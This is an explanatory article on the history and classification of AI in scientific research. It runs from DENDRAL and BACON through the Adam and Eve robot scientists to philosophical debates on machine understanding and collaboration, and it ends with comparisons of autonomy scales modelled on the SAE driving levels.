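# From research instrument to autonomous scientific collaborator: the stages of AI in science

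## What does scientific work consist of, and how did machines enter it?

Scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, when a group at Stanford University wrote a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Researchers now use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, search the literature, write code, choose experiments and prove theorems. Much of this software does only what a scientist has specified in advance, but some does more. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry with a construction that specialists had not found. Ross King of Cambridge and Chalmers, who has been building machines that do research since the early 2000s, counts this as a milestone in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Whether a system is an instrument or something closer to a colleague depends on which parts of research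 it does and who does the rest.

### The parts of a piece of research

One small problem in biology is finding which genes carry the instructions for yeast's enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Each enzyme has its instructions in one or more genes, but for some, called orphan enzymes, biologists know that the reaction takes place but not which gene is responsible. For decades they were puzzled about which yeast gene encodes 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that helps make lysine, one of the building blocks of protein.

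Somebody first has to choose that question over others, perhaps because the enzyme is a possible target for antifungal drugs. The biologist then forms a hypothesis that gene X encodes the enzyme, and works out what else should be true if it does. For instance, a yeast strain without gene X should respond unusually to extra lysine. The biologist designs a test with suitable controls, runs it, analyses the measurements, and becomes more or less confident in the hypothesis. Often the result leads to a new hypothesis, and the process repeats. Finally, the biologist reports what happened in enough detail for others to check it.

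Different parts of scientific work rely on different kinds of reasoning. In *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) distinguish three kinds. Abduction proposes a fact that would explain other facts, such as "gene X encodes this enzyme". Deduction works out what must follow if the proposal is true. Induction infers a general rule from many facts. The early programs each automated one or two of these and left the rest of the work to people.

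### Programs that took over one part

The Stanford program, DENDRAL, formed hypotheses. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts the fragments by mass, and a chemist then has to guess which molecule would break up that way. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted to automate this guessing because NASA planned to look for signs of life on Mars. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, call the program's three steps plan, generate and test. The planner applied rules of thumb from expert chemists to narrow the possibilities. The generator then listed every arrangement of the atoms that the rules still allowed, each exactly once. The tester predicted each candidate's spectrum and rejected the candidates whose spectra did not match the real one.

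In one example, a chemist enters the formula C12H14O and about ten known facts, including that the molecule has no methyl groups, and the generator returns 47 possible structures. The chemist can add more facts to shorten the list, or choose from it using judgement that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned new rules from molecules whose structures chemists already knew. Lindsay and colleagues attribute DENDRAL's high performance to the large amount of chemical knowledge it used. They also stress that its problem was fairly narrow and well defined, with a clear measure of success. People chose the problem and ran the spectrometer.

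BACON, from Carnegie Mellon University, did induction: it took tables of numbers and looked for laws. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe a search with a few simple rules. If some quantity stays constant, that is a law. If two quantities vary together, try their ratio or their product, and treat the answer as a new column in the table. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P), falls out in three moves:

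| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², the last column, which is constant. BACON could also introduce a quantity that was not in its data. Given measurements from mixing liquids of different temperatures, it found that the outcome depended on which liquids were mixed, and it assigned each liquid a number, which physicists call its specific heat.

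The planets in the table are imaginary, and the program's makers chose the figures to fit the law exactly. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a critique by a philosopher of science at Ghent University, objects to this and to a second of BACON's successes, the law for how light bends on entering water. That law concerns the sines of two angles, and BACON's makers had told the program to look at sines. The refraction tables that scholars actually relied on for centuries, Ptolemy's, would have led a curve-fitting program to a different and incorrect formula, because their figures follow an arithmetical pattern and not nature. (A later version of BACON did recover Kepler's law from distances for six real planets.)

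People can also manage the fitting step once somebody has prepared the data. In an experiment reported in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), 14 volunteers received Kepler's two columns of numbers without labels, and four found his law. Much of Kepler's achievement must have been in getting to those two columns. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledged that they were concerned with "just part of the whole process", and listed gathering data and inventing instruments among the parts they had left out.

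Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, also found hypotheses by connecting published papers that nobody had read side by side. If one literature connects A with B, and a separate literature connects B with C, then A may bear on C even though no paper mentions both. Swanson started from Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a later paper on software for such searches, recounts that a few reports described unusually viscous blood in Raynaud patients, while other reports that didn't mention Raynaud's said fish oil made blood less viscous. In 1986, Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. He wrote in a letter to an information science journal that a controlled trial in 32 patients soon gave the idea some support.

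Swanson compared the titles by hand to make that first connection, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, and only later wrote a program to search for such links systematically. The Scientist's *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections in the Literature* reported that biomedical researchers were slow to adopt it. Another of Swanson's links, between magnesium and migraine, had already been reported. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* describes a German article from 1973 reporting that magnesium injections had stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Other articles cited it only twice in the next fifteen years. Such a search can turn up forgotten findings as easily as unknown ones, so a person has to check whether a link is new.

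### Adam and Eve

All these programs depended on people for their data. By 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues had connected an AI system directly to laboratory equipment, which King regards as the first time this was done. But most discovery programs still did not "close the loop", as Sparkes and colleagues put it. In a closed loop, the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing which experiment to run.

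King's group, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, built a robot called Adam to do this for yeast genes and reported its results in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam was an automated laboratory the size of a small office cubicle, in which a computer controlled a freezer, incubators, liquid handlers and robot arms. The group gave it a logical model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes from many organisms, and a freezer of yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Adam worked on the question about 2-aminoadipate transaminase, among others, and the paper's *Supporting Online Material* describes what happened.

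The software first searched the model for reactions that had no known gene and whose loss should affect growth. For each reaction, it looked for a gene in another organism that encodes the same type of enzyme. For 2-aminoadipate transaminase, it found one in the brown rat. Proteins with similar sequences often share an ancestor and a function, so the software then searched for yeast genes similar to the rat gene and found three: YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W. Each match gave the hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes this enzyme.

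To turn a hypothesis into a prediction, the software used the model to find chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme. The laboratory had three of them in stock, including lysine. If a hypothesis is right, adding one of these chemicals should change growth by a different amount in the strain without that gene than in normal yeast. The test therefore compared normal and altered yeast, each with and without the chemical. Adam grew 24 samples of each of the four combinations on a single plate, arranged to guard against bias from some positions being better for growth than others.

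The robot then mixed and incubated the cultures and measured how much light they blocked, which indicates how much yeast they contain. From these readings the software drew growth curves and calculated quantities such as the growth rate. Most of the differences were small, because biologists had already found the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, so statistical methods were needed to identify which differences were real. The results fitted all three hypotheses.

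Choosing which experiment to do next is a separate problem. *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King's article in Scientific American, explains how Adam approaches it. Every hypothesis has a probability and every experiment a cost, and Adam looks for the series of experiments with the lowest expected cost of eliminating all hypotheses but one. Finding the best series is computationally very hard, so Adam uses an approximation. King's group demonstrated repeated cycles of experiment on a part of yeast biology where they already knew the answers.

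In all, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence. King's group checked the three transaminase genes by hand, using purified proteins, and their results matched Adam's. One database already listed YGL202W, so the enzyme was not a complete orphan. That leaves YJL060W and, with less certainty, YER152C as the new findings. The group called the knowledge modest but not trivial, which seems fair. Two years later, King knew of no outside laboratory that had tried to reproduce the work.

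One of the 20 conclusions, that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, was probably wrong. Adam's experiments gave strong evidence for it, since all 11 chemicals it tried had the predicted effect. But biologists already knew that this gene helps to regulate other enzymes, which could explain the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of yeast did not include regulation. More experiments of the same sort would not have exposed the mistake, because the software could not represent the rival explanation.

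Adam's domain was narrow in other ways too. It could propose little more than that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme and, from this, that a certain chemical affects a certain strain. It observed only the light passing through yeast. It broke down often enough to need a technician nearby. Some critics thought "laboratory assistant" a better name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues agreed that the robot was not an independent worker, but replied that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses and decide how to test them.

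The group's second robot, Eve, looked for drugs. Its designers planned for it to screen a library of 14,400 compounds until it had enough promising ones, retest those, and then use machine learning to relate their chemical structure to their effect and pick the next compounds to try. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* reports that Eve found new candidate drugs against *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the malaria parasites. Adam tested several explanations to find out which was true, while Eve searched a large set of options for the ones that scored best, which it could do without explaining anything.

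### The kinds of system in use now

Eve is what researchers now call a self-driving laboratory, in which software selects experiments, runs them on automated equipment and analyses the results in a closed loop. Chemists and materials scientists have since built many such laboratories, each for a range of experiments that people defined beforehand.

A predictive model learns from examples to give an output for a new input. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and a public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and the model has no role in deciding what the shape is used for.

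A language model is a predictive model that learns from an enormous body of writing to continue a passage of text. This training enables it to answer questions, summarise papers and write programs, but it can also produce false statements and references to papers that do not exist. An agent is a language model that plans, uses software or instruments, and acts on the results. For example, an agent can write code to analyse a dataset, run it, read the error message and try again. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, searched the web and equipment manuals, wrote code and carried out experiments on automated equipment.

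A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A small, trusted core of the program does the checking, so it does not matter whether a person or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. Proof assistants cannot check whether the mathematics describes the physical world, which still requires experiment.

King sorts scientific AI into four overlapping classes. An AI scientific assistant supports particular activities, such as literature search and prediction, under close human direction. In another version of the list, King puts predictive systems like AlphaFold first. An agentic scientific system carries out a multi-step computational project, from idea to written report, without necessarily acting in the physical world. A self-driving laboratory does physical experiments in a closed loop within a set domain. King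 reserves the term AI Scientist for a system that combines these abilities. Such a system draws on existing knowledge, forms hypotheses, tests them, interprets the results and revises its theories with some stated degree of autonomy, which King grades separately on a six-level scale. Adam qualifies despite its narrow scope. King classes a 2024 program named The AI Scientist as an agentic system instead, because it works only in software and its findings stayed close to the code it started from.

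King concludes that machines can now do the individual components of science, and that "the problem is integration". In this view, any break in the loop makes the system a tool again. Most systems still automate a single task, so a person usually carries the output of one program to the next, notices when a model has left something out, and decides which questions are worth asking. For any new system, then, who connects and directs the parts of research matters more than which parts it can do.

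## What distinguishes a tool, an assistant and a collaborator?

People now use the name "AI Scientist" for systems with very different jobs. The organisers of *AI for Science*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, called for shared definitions because without them nobody can "separate marketing from milestones". Four roles cover most of the range. A tool carries out an operation that a scientist specifies, and the scientist interprets the output. An assistant completes a multi-step piece of research toward a goal that a scientist sets, and the scientist checks the result. A collaborator supplies ideas or judgements that are essential to the result, and can revise them in discussion with people. An autonomous collaborator can also choose worthwhile questions and run a whole inquiry without step-by-step direction.

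These roles describe what a system does in one piece of work, so the same system can be a tool in one project and a collaborator in the next.

| | Tool | Assistant | Collaborator | Autonomous collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Scientist | Scientist | Usually the scientist | System |
| Who works out the steps? | Scientist | System | Both | System |
| Who supplies the decisive idea? | Scientist | Scientist | System, at least in part | System, at least in part |
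| Can the system object and revise? | No | It corrects its work when told to | Yes | Yes |
| Must it understand? | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Must it explain? | No | Enough for a scientist to check the work | Enough for people to argue with the idea | Enough for people to argue with the idea |
| Who answers for errors? | People | People | People | People |

A tool becomes an assistant when it works out the steps of a task for itself. An assistant becomes a collaborator when it contributes the idea and can defend or change it, and a collaborator is autonomous when it can also choose the question. People remain accountable at every stage, so accountability does not distinguish one stage from another.

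### Goals and ideas

Most research goals are part of larger ones. The makers of Adam, the yeast robot, told it to find genes for enzymes, and Adam then chose which genes and enzymes to test. So saying that a system "set its own goal" means little without saying how large the goal was. A system reaches the last stage only if it can find questions that specialists in the field would think worth answering.

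The decisive idea is the hypothesis, construction or experimental design without which people would probably have missed the result. It can be hard to say who had it. For *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) asked dozens of scientists how computers had led them to new ideas. From the answers and the literature, they identified three roles a machine might play.

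As a computational microscope, a machine shows people what no experiment can yet show them. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed previously unknown functions of the sugar molecules attached to it. A machine can also be a muse, whose surprising output leads people to new ideas. It could also be an agent of understanding, which finds the general idea itself and applies it to new phenomena. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues knew of no machine that had done this. They call the roles independent and non-exclusive, so a machine can play more than one and need not go through them in order.

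A computational microscope is a tool, and an agent of understanding would have much of what a collaborator needs. The muse is harder to classify. In one of the group's examples, researchers expected a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure to return densely packed NH₃ molecules, but it returned alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry, and chemists now apply the principle to matter at high pressure without running any simulation. The program made the decisive contribution if the result is the structure of ammonia, but the researchers did if it is the general principle.

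### Understanding

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the function of every protein. Scientists would use it, but they would also want to understand its predictions. To explain what understanding means, the group drew on *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, by the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003).

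On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as molecules hitting the walls of a container can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, without working out by how much. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on its users' skills and can change over time. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, according to a review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person or machine that fails it might still understand in some other way.

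The criterion appealed to people who build machines because it doesn't mention human beings, but Krenn found it difficult to apply to machines. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) traces the difficulty to the words "without performing exact calculations", since a computer does everything by calculating. Accepting any machine that takes short cuts would make the criterion too broad. A neural network that approximates a computationally demanding simulation skips the exact calculation, but Krenn and colleagues deny that this alone means it understands anything.

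They proposed two conditions, either of which would be enough for a machine to count as understanding a theory. The first is close to de Regt and Dieks's, but also requires the machine to use the consequences it recognises in a new context. The second is that the machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert. To test the second, a machine teaches a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart across a range of contexts, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. The referee has to question the teacher as well as the student because a good textbook can also produce a student who understands.

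Krenn and Champion concede that this test doesn't scale. Each trial needs people and time, so nobody can run it thousands of times while training a system. The original criterion has been more useful for judging what people learn from a machine. Krenn's group used to need weeks to work out why a computer-designed quantum experiment worked. They then wrote Theseus, a program that draws its designs as simplified graphs. From one of these graphs, they saw the underlying structure at once and extended it to more complex cases. The group clearly gained understanding, whether or not Theseus had any.

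### Explaining

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a more measurable test of teaching in 1988. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes its three levels. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner teaches this to people, who must then perform better than people who studied only the data. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games, classifies AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as only a weak learner by this standard.

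Muggleton and colleagues ran what they regard as the first successful demonstration of the ultra-strong level. Their program, Metagol, learns logical rules from examples. The 43 participants were cognitive science students in Germany, and the material was made to look like chemistry. Its made-up concept, "exothermic", had the same logical structure as the relation between grandparents and grandchildren.

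Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions that required the rule, and 5.24 on a similar set after reading Metagol's rules. Practice can't explain most of this gain, because a second group of 21 students, who read the rules before attempting any questions, averaged 4.33.

This is good evidence, but only for a modest claim. The students had a background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in, and the rule was one everybody knows under another name. They also could not ask about anything they didn't follow.

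Explanations can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) found, in experiments with simple two-player games, that a machine's rules helped people only if the rules stayed within a "cognitive window", a limit on how much people can usefully take in. People given rules outside this window did worse than people who learned unaided.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations from language models, which are much more readable than Metagol's, help people learn to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. The analysis covered 144 of the 150 participants. Some learned by themselves, some read the models' explanations, and some read short explanations by experts. On average, neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Among participants who had started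 well, the experts' explanations helped with the circuits and the models' didn't, but this finding is exploratory and needs repeating.

The explanations came from older models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may teach better. But three AI judges rated these explanations above the handwritten templates from earlier studies, and their ratings did not predict whether people would learn. Testing whether a system can explain its ideas therefore requires measuring what people can do after they receive the explanation.

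### Working together

Michie's test also covers only communication from machine to human, according to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023). A collaborator has to take in what the person says, which the test doesn't require of the machine.

Suppose a biologist asks for a comparison of two groups of mice, and the mice in one group are older. A tool makes the comparison. An assistant may mention the ages in its report. A collaborator would object that the comparison can't answer the biologist's question, propose a different comparison, and withdraw the objection if the biologist showed that age makes no difference here. It would have to respond to the reasons given, because a system that gives way whenever someone disagrees will abandon correct claims as readily as mistaken ones, and its agreement is no evidence that the biologist is right.

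Adam could not have answered the biologists' objection about the glutaminase gene, because its model of yeast had no way to represent it.

Philosophers have asked what more it takes for two people to be doing something together. Strangers who avoid each other on a crowded pavement respond to one another all the time, but they aren't walking together. Michael Bratman of Stanford University has developed one of the best-known answers. A 1992 paper of Bratman's names three features of "shared cooperative activity", which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, counts joint research among the examples and builds the shared intention out of five parts. For two mathematicians working on a proof,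 they would be:

- Each intends that the two of them prove the theorem.
- Each intends this to come about partly through the other's intention, and so not by trickery or force.
- Each intends that their plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other as they go.
- Each will keep to the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
- All this is more or less in the open between them.

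An AI agent comes closest to meeting the part about plans. If the mathematician decides to handle one case by hand, the agent can drop that case and adapt the rest of its plan, and anybody can check whether it has. It can also be somewhat open by writing its plan down for the mathematician, but the written plan may not match the process that produces its next step.

Whether an AI agent can intend anything is more contentious. Bratman describes intentions largely by what they do. Someone who intends to visit Boston looks for a way to get there, rules out buying a ticket to Paris for the same dates, and doesn't reconsider the trip without new information. An AI agent with a goal and a half-finished plan does much of this. But Bratman is writing about people, and extending his account to software requires a further argument.

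Agents do worst on the fourth part. An agent usually keeps going because somebody started it, and it may continue long after the mathematician has lost interest. A programmer could make it stop when that happens, but at least one side would still lack the trust Bratman has in mind, in which each carries on because it can rely on the other to do so.

None of this proves that a machine can't collaborate, because Bratman offers the five parts as sufficient for acting together, not necessary. Others set stricter conditions. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2023) argues that collaborators must have similar status and comparable powers of intentional action, and calls for a sharp line between real peers and imitations. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that joint action rests on a joint commitment, which entitles each partner to rebuke the other for not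 doing their part (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Bratman disagrees, since the members of a string quartet could deny owing each other anything and still play together.

Responsiveness seems the most important of these conditions for science. Two researchers can argue about a flawed proof and repair it whatever their commitments to each other, but not if one of them can't take in what the other says. Responsiveness also has the advantage that an observer can test for it.

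### Stuart's argument

Michael Stuart, a philosopher at the University of York, argues that no current system understands anything in the way that scientists do. The argument in Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, concerns pragmatic understanding, which is roughly understanding how to do things with something, such as a piano, a theory or a laboratory animal. It goes as follows:

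1. Pragmatic understanding requires skills and not just abilities. Eyesight is an ability. Spotting tumours in x-rays is a skill, because people learn it through practice and control how they use it.
2. The skill must also be an achievement, so whoever has it must be responsible, and potentially praiseworthy, for having gained it.
3. To be responsible, one must be aware of the consequences of one's actions and have control over them.
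4. Current and near-future algorithms have neither awareness nor control in this sense.
5. Therefore they have no pragmatic understanding.

Stuart adds that scientists need skill with the concepts in an explanation to grasp it, so in many scientific cases a system without pragmatic understanding can't have explanatory understanding either.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Stuart doesn't try to prove. The paper accepts what it describes as the majority view in the philosophy of AI, citing works from 2007 to 2020. It briefly gives some reasons for this view, including that an algorithm is a set of rules, and rules are not agents. It also says that an algorithm's symbols have no connection to things in the world, so AlphaFold does not know what a protein is.

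That is persuasive for AlphaFold, but less so for systems that act. Adam's symbols were connected to real yeast through robot arms and measurements, and the results of its experiments changed which hypotheses it accepted. Chai and Railton (2026) write in *Agency in Humans and AI* that AI development increasingly draws on systems' capacity to exercise some degree of agency. Some agency is not enough for responsibility. Stuart notes that no court would try a large group of dogs as it would a human adult, however much harm they did together. So the premise may well be true of responsibility, even if it is too strong to say that algorithms can't act.

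The second premise looks weaker. If surgeons could give a beginner a radiologist's skill at reading x-rays overnight, the beginner would deserve no praise, but could find tumours, explain which signs revealed them and teach others to see them. It would be odd to deny that the beginner understands x-rays. Stuart already allows that adults understand stop signs without deserving praise for it, though this is, for Stuart, a deviant kind of understanding that is of less interest in science. So deserving praise isn't necessary for understanding in general.

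Stuart replies that without the responsibility requirement, we would have to credit calculators, telescopes and particle colliders with understanding, since their abilities far exceed ours. But a test for understanding can require more than ability without requiring responsibility. A telescope fails both conditions that Krenn and colleagues proposed, because it can't recognise the consequences of a theory and use them in a new context, and it can't teach an astronomer anything by answering questions.

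The argument therefore supports a conclusion about praise and blame more than about what a system can contribute. Stuart partly agrees, and accepts AI as a collaborator in two weaker senses. In the functional sense, a collaborator is anything whose contribution has enough of certain kinds of value. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi and colleagues supply the list Stuart uses, which includes relevance, originality, control, effort, leadership and whether the project could have done without the contribution. In the distributed sense, the understanding belongs to a whole laboratory, which combines the abilities of its software with the skills and responsibility of its people.

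Both senses are broad enough to include instruments. A particle collider makes a relevant contribution that physicists can't do without, and a microscope is as much a part of a laboratory as an agent is. If the word "collaborator" is to separate some systems from instruments, a collaborator has to do something that instruments can't, and revising an idea in response to criticism is a good candidate.

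Stuart's argument explains why accountability belongs in its own row. Someone has to vouch for the work and answer for its errors, which is why journals make this a condition of authorship. A system can help by recording what it did, but someone still has to bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Hard cases

AlphaFold has had an enormous effect on biology, but it is a tool by these criteria because people specify the operation and interpret the output. ICML's organisers class it as a tool because scientists "retain full authority". *What is an AI Scientist?*, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also lists it as a tool.

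A technician who follows instructions to the letter understands a great deal, can object, and can be blamed for carelessness, none of which is true of AlphaFold. Yet in that experiment the technician may contribute no more to the ideas than a machine would. Stuart reports a similar point about art by the philosopher Claire Anscomb, that a lead artist can change the main idea of a work, while assistants can change only small details. Because the roles describe contributions rather than abilities, a capable person can have a minor role. If the technician notices that the controls are contaminated and this changes the conclusion, they have supplied an essential judgement and become a collaborator.

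A doctoral student often gets the problem from a supervisor and then finds the idea that solves it. Most scientists would call the student at least a collaborator, so a collaborator doesn't have to choose the question. A collaborator doesn't need equal standing either. Bratman (2008) restricts one version of the theory to groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as two people singing a duet. That restriction would exclude many research groups, and it would be unreasonable to deny that a machine is a collaborator because a scientist can overrule it.

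In the last case, a system's wrong answer inspires the right one. A chemist reads a proposed reaction, and seeing why it can't work gives the chemist the idea for one that does. The chemist might never have had the idea without the system, but it is still the chemist's idea, and a misprint in a handbook could have had the same effect. The system is purely a muse here, not a collaborator, because it contributed nothing that it could defend or improve. It would be different if the chemist explained the flaw and the system then proposed the repair.

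### Autonomy without collaboration

A system can be collaborative without much autonomy, or the reverse, so collaboration is not a halfway point on the way to autonomy. Krenn, with the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by colliding black holes. Hundreds of researchers had been improving such detectors for 20 to 30 years. The system found more than a dozen new designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. Krenn's team can confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of study they still didn't understand the principle behind the designs.

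People had set the goal, so the system was autonomous only in the design work, which it did without help. People can check its detector designs and perhaps build them, but they can't discuss them with the system. More autonomy would not have made the designs easier to follow, and might have made them harder, since people would have seen even less of how they came about. According to Stuart, some artists find AI a better collaborator when it isn't very autonomous and does more or less what they ask, with a little "controlled uncertainty".

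Krenn and Champion suggest a separate "Teacher AI" that would explain other machines' solutions with diagrams, new examples and exercises. They don't think that looking inside the machine that found a solution is necessarily the best way to learn from it, since people don't learn from each other by inspecting brains. When they wrote, they had seen no practical effort to build a Teacher AI.

A machine that truly understands something may not always be able to explain it to people. Krenn and colleagues believed in 2022 that it always could, however far its understanding went beyond current knowledge, but Krenn and Champion are less certain. People rely on simplified models because their memory and speed are limited, and a machine without those limits may arrive at models that people can't follow.

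## How have researchers divided the path into stages?

Most scales of scientific autonomy follow one written for cars. In January 2014, SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, published a standard with six levels of driving automation. *SAE defines six levels of driving automation* (Robohub, 2014), by a member of the responsible committee, lists them as no automation, driver assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Inagaki's *自動運転レベル* ("Levels of Automated Driving", 2018) reports that a 2016 revision clarified what the person and the system each do at every level, and under what conditions.

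### The driving levels and where they mislead

Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN modelled a scale for science on the SAE levels. In *科学AIの自律性レベル* ("Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation", 2024), Takahashi explains that a person drives at the three lowest SAE levels, with varying amounts of help. At the next level, conditional automation, the system drives in certain settings, such as motorways, but a person must step in when necessary. With high automation, the system needs no human help under specified conditions. With full automation, it can drive anywhere, and the person only names the destination.

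This appealed to people who automate research, probably because automation is, as Takahashi argues, more valuable the less often and less directly people have to instruct it. Cruise control is better than holding down a pedal, for example, and a car that drives itself to a typed address is better still.

But a drive has a known destination, and anybody can check whether the car has arrived. Scientists often don't know where an inquiry will end. A car that changed its destination would be faulty, whereas sometimes the best thing scientists do is notice that they were asking the wrong question. A scale for research therefore needs a step beyond full automation, at which the system also chooses what to investigate.

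Road scenes are also easier for software to interpret than experimental data. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026), which presents a scale for large shared facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources, uses the example of a stop sign. The sign is recognisable in a raw camera image, whereas the raw output of an X-ray scanner is unintelligible until software has reconstructed the object, which takes time. Suppose a crack grows through a sample at one micrometre per second, and the system has to follow it to within a tenth of a micrometre. The crack covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, so with a tenfold safety margin the system has 10 milliseconds to read the detector, work out what is happening and move the equipment. Sending a single 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network link takes about 80 milliseconds. A system that misses the deadline can only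 record what happened, however capable its software.

The SAE levels also combine how much the system does with where it can do it, since high and full automation differ in the range of roads the system can handle. Takahashi deliberately leaves the difficulty of the problem out of the levels for science. A system might soon form hypotheses freely about trivial problems, while systems for harder problems still only search through options that people have listed.

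### The main scales

Three of the scales for science start at level 0, as SAE's driving scale does. The table lists them beside the SAE levels, but a level number does not mean the same thing in every column.

| Level | SAE (driving) | King | *AutoResearch AI* | Takahashi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | No scientific autonomy: the system does only the calculations people request | Human only | Calculation |
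| 1 | Driver assistance | Task autonomy: one bounded task | Human-led, AI-assisted | Search inside a closed system |
| 2 | Partial automation | Workflow autonomy: several linked tasks, with repeated human selection or approval | Human-verified, AI-executed | Search that requires experiments |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Closed-loop autonomy: the system chooses and runs experiments on a question people have set | AI-led, human-assisted | Hypotheses in a fixed form |
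| 4 | High automation | Research-programme autonomy: the system sets subsidiary questions in a broad field that people choose | AI-autonomous | Hypotheses in any form |
| 5 | Full automation | Open-ended autonomy: the system finds important problems and invents concepts and methods | | Planning research toward a given purpose |
| 6 | | | | Choosing the purpose |

King's levels describe how much people intervene. At workflow autonomy, people carry information from one step to the next and decide which proposals to pursue. At closed-loop autonomy, they fix the objective and the available actions in advance, then don't intervene in individual experiments. At research-programme autonomy, they set only high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review. King would like the field to use one framework instead of several overlapping ones, which is reasonable because researchers have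 published at least eight.

The shortest scale has three levels: tool, analyst and scientist. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from a network of researchers on autonomous laboratories, takes it from earlier surveys. A tool carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision. An analyst performs analysis within limits that people set. A scientist formulates hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry on its own. The scale is easy to remember, but its top level covers everything from a robot that guesses the function of a gene to a system that founds a new field.

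The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) bases its levels largely on who has the authority to validate the work. At L1, people organise the research and use AI to help with searching, summarising or drafting. At L2, the AI does substantial work, such as writing code and running analyses, but people decide whether the results are valid and whether to continue. At L3, the AI leads, and people supervise and handle exceptions but no longer have to check every important step. At L4, routine work needs no human involvement, though institutions may still audit it.

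Even a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper is still at L2 if a person has to check whether the paper is right. For this reason, *AutoResearch AI* puts The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, at L2, and treats L3 as a level that no current system has properly reached. This standard is strict but useful, because generating a plausible paper has become much easier than checking it.

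Takahashi's levels can be distinguished by what people have to supply. At level 0 they supply the whole program. At level 1 they supply a set of possible answers and a way to score them, and the computer can search without new information from the outside world, as in Go or theorem proving. DENDRAL is at level 1, even though it proposed molecular structures, because it applied a finite set of rules that people had written. At level 2 the score comes from a real experiment. For example, a RIKEN group used a robot to search for the best way to turn stem cells into retinal cells. The software picked about 150 sets of conditions out of hundreds of millions, and the search took months, whereas skilled specialists had needed years.

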